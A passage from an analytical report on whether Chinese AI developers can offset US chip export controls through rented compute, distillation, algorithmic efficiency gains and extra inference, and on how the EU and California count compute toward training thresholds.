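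Four days before the bureau filed the rule, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure computing capacity abroad. They had also rushed to buy memory chips before the December 2024 controls. Renting early may help them less, because they could keep the chips they bought but can use rented capacity only as long as the data centre can lawfully provide it.

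### Replacing a million rented chips

If Chinese companies lost all of their rented compute, about 1 million H100e, Huawei would need about 14 months to replace it at its 2026 output of roughly 880,000 H100e a year. This assumes that every new Huawei chip would go to a company that had lost rented compute. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output much lower, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. At that rate, replacing the rented compute would take between two and a half and six and a half years.

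Even these times are too short, because Huawei could not meet demand before the rule. Each chip that goes to a former renter is one that another Chinese company does not get, so China's total compute rises only if Huawei makes more chips than it otherwise would have. If the new demand led Huawei to produce 10% more over the following year, the extra 88,000 H100e would offset about 9% of the loss. That increase may be optimistic, because memory is in short supply.

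The loss also grows over time. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would be renting 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2027. If the rule ended all of these rentals, an extra 88,000 H100e would offset only 3% of the loss. But licences, the exemption and rentals below the limit will preserve some of the capacity. If they preserved half, the same extra production would offset 6% of the remaining loss.

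Smugglers could respond faster than Huawei, as they did after the H20 restriction. To replace a third of the lost million within a year, they would have to bring in about 70% more compute than they did in 2025, and they would face the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia. If American developers rent the chips that Chinese companies have to give up, the gap between the two countries will widen by more than China's loss.

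### Distillation

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs, can save a developer a lot of compute because finding a good answer often takes much more compute than learning from one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts. To get one useful example from the model's own work, its developer has to generate and check about 200 solutions. If a stronger model solves the problem half the time, the developer can get the same example from about two attempts. A worked solution also shows the student each step, which is far more informative than a mark of right or wrong.

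The developer can then use that example many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that being able to reuse the result of one expensive query appealed to companies short of compute. A student model can also be much smaller than its teacher, and a model with a tenth as many parameters needs roughly a tenth of the compute for each word it produces. Distillation therefore helps with shortages of both training and inference compute.

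Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should work together on programming problems, then trained a smaller model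 to do the planning.

These documents are good evidence that distillation is common, but not that it explains the abilities of China's best models. Shanghai Jiao Tong's 10,750 examples improved a model that Alibaba had already trained at much greater expense. The largest projects may also be missing from these documents, because a company that broke an American developer's terms of service would have reason to keep quiet about it.

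American AI companies object to the practice. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that in November 2026 US laboratories joined Washington in trying to block the practice. In September, US officials had publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In talks in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique, though they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

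Distillation usually leaves the student behind its teacher, because the teacher has to exist before anyone can copy its answers, and collecting and training on those answers takes time. If this takes four months, a developer that relies on distillation will trail the leader by at least four months, and by longer if the leader uses its best model internally before releasing it. The student also gets little help on problems that the teacher cannot solve. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and make developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

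A student model can still overtake its teacher in particular skills if its developer keeps training it by other means. Distillation saves compute, so a developer that is behind could use it to catch up and then put the saved compute into new experiments of its own. But those experiments need chips, and a developer under export controls has fewer than the leader.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement. The official's view supports tighter control of American models, and people close to Chinese companies have reason to emphasise those companies'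 own advances.

A controlled experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same compute, including a stronger model's outputs in the training data of only one, then measure how much more compute the other needs to catch up. This would measure distillation's compute-equivalent gain for one model and one set of tasks. To apply the result to Chinese companies, researchers would also need to know how many outputs from American models those companies used, which the American developers' records could partly show.

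It would remain unclear how much of this distillation the chip controls caused. Developers elsewhere, including those with plenty of chips, also use the technique because it makes models cheaper to run. The Chinese government has its own reasons to promote it. In January 2026 eight of its agencies issued a policy package for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, without telling companies to use American models. The controls probably made distillation more valuable to Chinese developers, but many of them would have used it anyway.

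## Experiments and statistics on algorithmic efficiency

Unlike distillation, better training methods don't depend on having a stronger model to learn from, and there is good evidence that they improve quickly. It is much less clear whether a developer with few chips gets the full benefit of these methods or could keep finding new ones.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on how well it predicts the next word in standard collections of text. A model's loss measures its error on this task. They assumed that loss falls as models and their training data grow:

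loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *D* is the amount of text it learns from. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated each year of progress as equivalent to multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors, and estimated the factors that best fit the results. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), roughly a threefold fall each year.

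Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI abilities, and found a rate about twice as fast. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single capability scale and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)).

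This estimate is fragile because *k* is hard to measure. Researchers need several models of different sizes trained with the same methods, and only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough public data. Llama 2 implied a fourfold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 implied a 20-fold fall. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Estimates that focus on developers catching up are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training, the training that follows the main run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, who led both statistical studies, gives a best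 guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

Experiments give lower rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed progress from 2012 to 2023 by training small models and found a rate of about 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held constant.

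| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in required compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, at fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× | 1.3 years |
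| Epoch AI | Best guess including post-training | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI | Most efficient models at a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 7 to 10 months |

A developer that loses 90% of its compute would therefore regain its old level of effective compute in 2.1 years at the threefold rate and in 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Most of this recovery is ordinary progress, which does not count towards the offset share. If methods ordinarily improve threefold a year, they improve ninefold in two years. To offset the whole loss in that time, the developer would need ten times that improvement, which is 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year.

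A restricted developer's rivals also keep improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose everyone's efficiency triples each year, but the restricted developer's compute stays constant. After two years, that developer has nine times its original effective compute, while a rival that follows the fivefold trend has 225 times its original amount.

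### Why the estimates differ so much

The statistical studies have few suitable models to work with, and small samples can produce absurd results. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If this pair reflected a trend, compute requirements would fall 244 million-fold a year.

Another problem is that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. But companies with more compute may also have better methods, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho calls this objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

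Distillation can also inflate the figures. A distilled model's training compute usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model, so the distilled model looks more efficient than it is. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. But the higher catch-up rate may be the relevant one for a restricted developer, because it can learn from the companies ahead of it.

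Errors in the compute figures could instead make the estimates too low. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Anthropic's Claude models. If outsiders made the same mistake about other recent models, those models are more efficient than the studies assume, and the true rate of progress is higher.

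Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about leading models. It found that their compute had grown almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers had raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But it also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic's private methods would count as one of these differences between developers.

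If much of the progress in algorithmic efficiency comes from methods that companies keep secret, a developer short of chips cannot learn them from published papers. It has to find them itself or obtain them some other way.

### Gains that grow with compute

Adding up the known innovations gives far less progress than the statistical estimates. At the rate found in the 2024 study, methods for pre-training, the main training run, should have become about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with ablation experiments, replacing one component of a small modern model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that most language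 models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Some of the missing gains may appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, at a range of sizes. For each type they fitted a curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

*C* is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. At these values, halving the avoidable loss would take about 31,000 times as much compute with LSTMs and about 1,700 times as much with Transformers.

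The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a high loss that small models can reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, implies a compute-equivalent gain of 352 from the switch to early Transformers.

The other change that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. A developer following that advice with 100 times as much compute would make its model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, so each would increase tenfold. The new rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model that demonstrated it. It hardly matters for small models but brought an estimated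 3.7-fold efficiency gain at the 2023 scale.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, of which the two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of about 1,300. Because the gains multiply, they compare the contributions on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes make up 88% of the total.

This implies that developers with little compute have benefited less from algorithmic progress. In the LSTM era, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would have had an avoidable loss about 17% higher. Transformers improved both developers' models but widened the difference to about 24%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years.

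Every serious AI developer already uses Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, or something better. A restricted developer today would therefore fall further behind in this way only if future innovations also depend on scale, and two past examples are weak evidence that they will. The examples also show that a growth rate measured against an old baseline can mislead. The efficiency of ever larger modern models appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the whole increase comes from using the same methods with more compute.

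### How far to trust the extrapolation

The models in these experiments were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that if the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. This assumes that the curves still match the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP. Without that condition the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but the condition is reasonable because the experiments measured those losses directly.

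The LSTM curve is probably the less reliable of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to train Transformers well at large scales, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. If better settings made LSTMs improve faster with compute, the Transformer's advantage would shrink. Gundlach and colleagues cite SGD, an old training procedure, as a precedent. Researchers long considered it unsuitable for Transformers, until others found settings that made it work nearly as well as newer procedures.

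An independent check supports the shorter part of the extrapolation. The curves imply that Transformers were 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute levels. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated 20 to 50 times from published results on machine translation. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the figure of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

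Better data may be an exception to the rule that small developers gain little. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the gain was 12.0 from newer data and 3.7 from newer methods. This budget is about a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so even a developer with very few chips could have had these gains.

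The result partly reflects the tests, which were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Dataset makers often select text that helps with such questions. Some good data also takes a lot of compute to make, because companies increasingly use large models to write or filter it. A developer short of chips therefore needs its own large model or depends on other companies' models and datasets.

### Compute needed to find better methods

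The economic estimates of how easily researchers can replace compute in AI research range from hardly at all to very easily. Another approach is to add up the compute used to develop past innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or earlier models in the same series. For each one, Barnett calculated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper, and the speed of the hardware.

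Many of these innovations took little computation. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Nine of the 36 took almost none, because they produce the same results as an older method more efficiently and researchers did not need to train whole models to test them. Such methods can still require many chips. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over a large cluster, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

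Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half if they had been limited to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

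A count of innovations doesn't measure their value, and some matter far more than others. Weighting them by value might make the caps look even less effective, because the Transformer, the most important innovation on the list, would have been possible under either cap. A researcher with eight H100s today has roughly 90 times the computing speed that the Transformer's inventors used.

However, Barnett's figures count only the compute used in published experiments. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea and later tests of whether it works in large models. They also cover only pre-training methods that developers have disclosed, which excludes the techniques behind reasoning models and companies' secret improvements. Doubling every figure would make little difference, because the figures differ by many orders of magnitude, but a tenfold undercount could matter.

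On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips may have used more than they needed. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of improvement. The Barnett estimates therefore measure the compute inventors used, which may be more or less than the minimum they needed.

The compute used per innovation also rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost none. Computing speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the trend. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That is more than the roughly 760 H100s that a Chinese company may rent abroad without a licence under the November 2026 rule. A fixed limit that allowed half of past innovations could therefore block most future ones. However,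 part of the growth may reflect researchers using whatever compute they have.

### Testing ideas at small and large scales

An invention developed with little compute is of little use until someone knows that it works in a large model. Sanderson and colleagues divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. The compute-dependent group includes the Transformer and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word. The compute-independent group includes layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position in a text.

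They used published results to estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, but only about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. They then tested the distinction by training small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
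|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to run the attention step | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues classed the last two changes as compute-dependent. Both reduced efficiency in the smaller model and had almost no effect in the larger one. This fits the prediction that they improve with scale, but neither made training more efficient. The compute-independent changes helped in both models, but their combined benefit fell by nearly half as the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these changes would help small developers more than large ones.

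The experiments are too small to show whether it would. They cover only two sizes, and training stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. The classification is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, while Sanderson and colleagues assigned it a much larger gain and said that its main benefits come in very large models.

Writing about this research, Josephson concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's figure for the Transformer suggests that the compute was needed more for validation than for invention. A laboratory with restricted compute could have invented the Transformer but would have had more trouble finding out how good it was.

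The 2020 scaling rule, which recommended using most additional compute for larger models, was wrong partly because the experiments behind it used models that were too small. Developers followed it for about two years. A laboratory that can run only small tests is more likely to make such mistakes, and it may also reject a method that would have worked at a larger scale.

A restricted developer can skip many large experiments by learning from those run elsewhere. Under a worldwide cap, no one would be running them, so restrictions on one country should slow its progress less than a worldwide cap would. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model a slowdown that affects the whole field. They assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress too.

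Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependent methods as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress instead of chips would fail if compute kept growing. Developers would get larger gains from methods they already had, even if nobody published a new one.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company producing strong models despite restrictions. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. According to Sanderson and colleagues, training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months on a cluster of 2,000 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, performed about as well or slightly worse and took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about eleven times as many.

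At a rental price of $2 an hour, V3's chip time would cost about $5.6 million, the figure usually quoted as its training cost. This covers only the training of the released model, not earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries or the purchase of the chips. If the final run took the same share of research and development compute as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax or OpenAI, DeepSeek's total compute cost would have been between $25 million and $58 million. Some observers also doubt the reported hours, but even a total several times higher would be modest for a model of this quality.

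Several design choices reduced the need for chips. V3 uses mixture of experts, which reduces the computation for each word. Its "multi-head latent attention" compresses what the model stores about earlier text, which saves memory. Mixed-precision training does some calculations with shorter numbers, which take less time and space. DeepSeek also reorganised the computation to cope with the H800's slow links to other chips.

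In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of that model's release, with less training compute. Many people took this as evidence that the controls had failed, or had even made DeepSeek more inventive.

The redesign around the slow links was very likely a response to the controls, but the other choices are harder to attribute to them. Mixture of experts increases traffic between chips, so it is an odd response to slow links, although it makes sense for a company with too few chips. But the basic idea dates from 1991, and Google researchers, who had plenty of compute, had already used it to train language models about seven times faster.

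Most of V3's other methods also came from elsewhere. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for V3. That count may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. The catalogue cannot show whether the controls led DeepSeek to adopt other people's methods sooner.

Epoch AI finds R1's rapid progress less surprising if methods improve several-fold every year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from other models' outputs. This explanation fits R1 better than V3. Over the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3, a threefold annual improvement would reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 1.6, and a tenfold improvement by a factor of 2.6, both far below the 11-fold difference in compute between the two models.

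The size of this difference does not show that scarcity caused it. Llama 3.1 405B is a poor baseline because it used all its parameters for every word and was not the most efficient model of its time. Differences this large between developers are also common. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found gaps of up to 61-fold. DeepSeek may simply have been an unusually good laboratory. A better test would compare it with equally skilled companies that had more chips, but no public study has done this.

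DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Sanderson and colleagues quote this statement second-hand. It is some evidence that DeepSeek had not fully replaced its missing chips, since a company that had done so would have little reason to complain. It is also compatible with scarcity having encouraged efficiency, since a company can become more efficient in response to a shortage and still be worse off.

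The controls probably explain some of DeepSeek's engineering but not most of its efficiency. Any advantage over its rivals would have been temporary, because DeepSeek published its methods in detail and American companies could run them on far more chips.

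## Training limits and computation at the time of use

Better training methods help a developer build a stronger model within a compute limit. The developer can also train a smaller model and give it more inference compute for each question, which training thresholds and caps don't count. OpenAI made this approach prominent in September 2024 with o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

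### How more computation improves an answer

A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it generates, about two operations for every parameter it uses. A model that answers a hard problem immediately has only a few tokens' worth of computation to solve it. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can split the problem into steps, build on earlier results and correct mistakes.

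A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59. Ten attempts by this model are as good as one attempt by a stronger model that succeeds 40% of the time, if something can pick out the correct answer. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but it can't check a business plan in the same way. The weaker model also needs a reasonable chance of success on each attempt. If *p* is 0.1%, 59 attempts give only a 6% chance of solving the problem.

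A search method compares partial solutions and spends more compute on the promising ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It reached an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but the same network reached only 3,055 without it. Elo ratings rank players by their results, and the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so search probably helps much less in most other work.

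### How much training compute it replaces

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold without losing performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small model with extra compute per question could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi uses the 14-fold figure to argue that safety tests with short answers can badly underestimate a model's capabilities.

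*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that early reasoning models achieved a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on some tests of science and mathematics. This gain reflects both the models' longer answers and the reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers.

Ruiloba Portilla also measured the exchange directly, using public test results for many models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models at one level of training compute needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%. The best models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but these token counts differ only 14-fold. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models with about a tenth of the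 training compute needed about ten times as many tokens.

Token counts overstate the extra computation, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with a tenth of the training compute builds a model about 3.2 times smaller. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

This exchange rate is uncertain. The results come from different developers at different dates, so some models may have done better because of better training methods rather than more compute. Outsiders also had to estimate the training compute of most private models. There are too few results to show whether the rate is changing.

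### Tasks on which the exchange fails

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model took nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every token budget, and that the benefit of extra tokens varied with the task. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, an increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

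The larger model tended to gain more from higher reasoning effort on the harder tests. Each model was compared at only two settings on each test, low and high effort, but the pattern is consistent with the fact that a model that almost never gets a step right gains little from trying again. Ord argues that extra inference helps most when people can verify the answer objectively or when the task takes a person a long time. Results on SciCode suggest that for some of these tasks, a developer needs more training compute to benefit from more inference.

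Extra inference also eventually stops helping. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. The curve of training and inference combinations that give the same score is roughly L-shaped. The elasticity of substitution between the two is high only near the corner of the L, where a developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other. Further along either arm, more of one cannot make up for less of the other.

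On most tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores peaked, although the gain from each increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. The analysis covered only single runs of each test. Making repeated attempts and selecting among them might raise peak scores on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

### Training once and answering many times

Developers train a model once, but inference takes compute every time someone uses it. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives rough figures of 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens for GPT-4-level models. Training such a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

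If the developer instead trains a smaller model with a tenth of the compute and compensates by using 14.4 times as many tokens per answer, the ratio in the GPQA result, each answer takes about 9 × 10^15 FLOP.

| Number of answers | Total compute, large model | Total compute, small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 billion | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 10 billion | 8.0 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
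| 1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^27 | 9.1 × 10^27 |

The small model uses less total computation up to about 7.6 billion answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day would pass that point in just over a week, but a research group that asks a million questions would not reach it. The small model also takes longer to answer unless the developer can split the work into parallel attempts.

A company can reduce the cost by using long reasoning only where it matters. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy question. A company can't make this choice with training compute, because a larger model costs more to run on every question.

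Under a training cap, a developer may have to use more computation per answer. With the same chips, it could then give only about 22% as many answers as with the large model. The cap would still limit how widely people could use the capability, even if it did not prevent the capability from existing. That limit matters if the concern is large numbers of AI systems doing jobs or research. It helps much less against someone who needs a few good answers about building a weapon.

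### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord's original essay of February 2025 argued that inference could "derail" governance based on training thresholds. It proposed a rule of thumb for converting inference into training compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a gain of 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ord rounds this up to 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with compute well below both the EU and California thresholds could then match models above them.

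In a post replying to this argument, Ruiloba Portilla argues that training thresholds remain useful because models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference, and because extra inference eventually stops helping. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow in a governance programme at MIRI, a research organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but the post gives a personal view rather than MIRI's.

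Ord and Ruiloba Portilla agree on how much inference is needed to replace a given amount of training. Ord's rule implies that replacing one order of magnitude of training takes 1.43 orders of magnitude more inference, almost exactly the figure that Ruiloba Portilla reports. Even at the lower rate of 14 times as much inference for each tenfold reduction in training, replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take about 3,000 times as many tokens, which is within Ord's 10,000. They disagree about whether a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use that many tokens well.

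Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute per task on a set of visual puzzles as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But OpenAI had also trained o3 differently, and versions of o3 scored 76 to 88% on the puzzles, compared with 25 to 32% for versions of o1, so much of the improvement may have come from training. The comparison does not show that a single model can keep improving as its compute per task increases 10,000-fold.

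Ord was more cautious in October 2025, writing that inference could "potentially undermine" thresholds but that governments need not abandon them. Developers can give extra inference to large models too, and the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. On current evidence, this is the better view. A training threshold can still identify the models most likely to be the strongest, but it cannot guarantee that models below it lack a particular capability.

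### How much of a cap's effect inference could offset

MIRI's technical governance team has proposed prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that without this cap a developer would have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and that extra inference makes its capped model perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP. The developer has then recovered 9% of the lost effective compute on the linear scale and half of the delay on the logarithmic scale.

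Both figures are for tasks where extra inference substitutes well for training compute. They are also based on the assumption that the developer would not have used that inference without a training cap, though developers have reasons to use long reasoning even without one.

The proposal would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP for training after the main run, including reinforcement learning. This should make it harder to replace training with computation at the time of use, because reasoning models learn to use long answers during this later training. According to Ord, xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on such training for Grok 4, a thousand times the proposed limit. It is unclear how good a reasoning model a developer could make within the limit, especially if the model could learn from the outputs of stronger models.

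### Inference inside training

Developers also use inference to make better models. They can have a model work on difficult problems for a long time, train a new model on the best solutions, and repeat. This method is known as iterated distillation and amplification.

AlphaGo Zero used search to play games against itself in batches of 25,000, and its developers trained its network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved network made the next round of search stronger. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had far surpassed every human player.

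Ord considers it unclear whether the method would take language models as far as it took Go programs. A Go program receives a definite result after each game, while a language model working on an essay or a business decision does not. In October 2025, Ord noted that AI companies had not yet visibly succeeded with the method, although reports suggested that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to help train o3.

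Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell 73-fold a year, which makes it cheaper to generate long solutions for training. This estimate is very uncertain, and averaging the same data another way, with one outlier removed, gave 27-fold. Cheap inference makes this training cycle affordable, but it isn't evidence that developers have made it work.

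Inference used to answer customers does not count toward a model's training total, however long the answers are, but under EU law inference used to generate solutions for training does, and it can push a developer over the threshold. However, Ord points out that the EU requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a company could improve a model substantially and use it internally without outsiders knowing.

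### What the thresholds count

The EU's AI Act counts compute used for any activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. It explicitly lists pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

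| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
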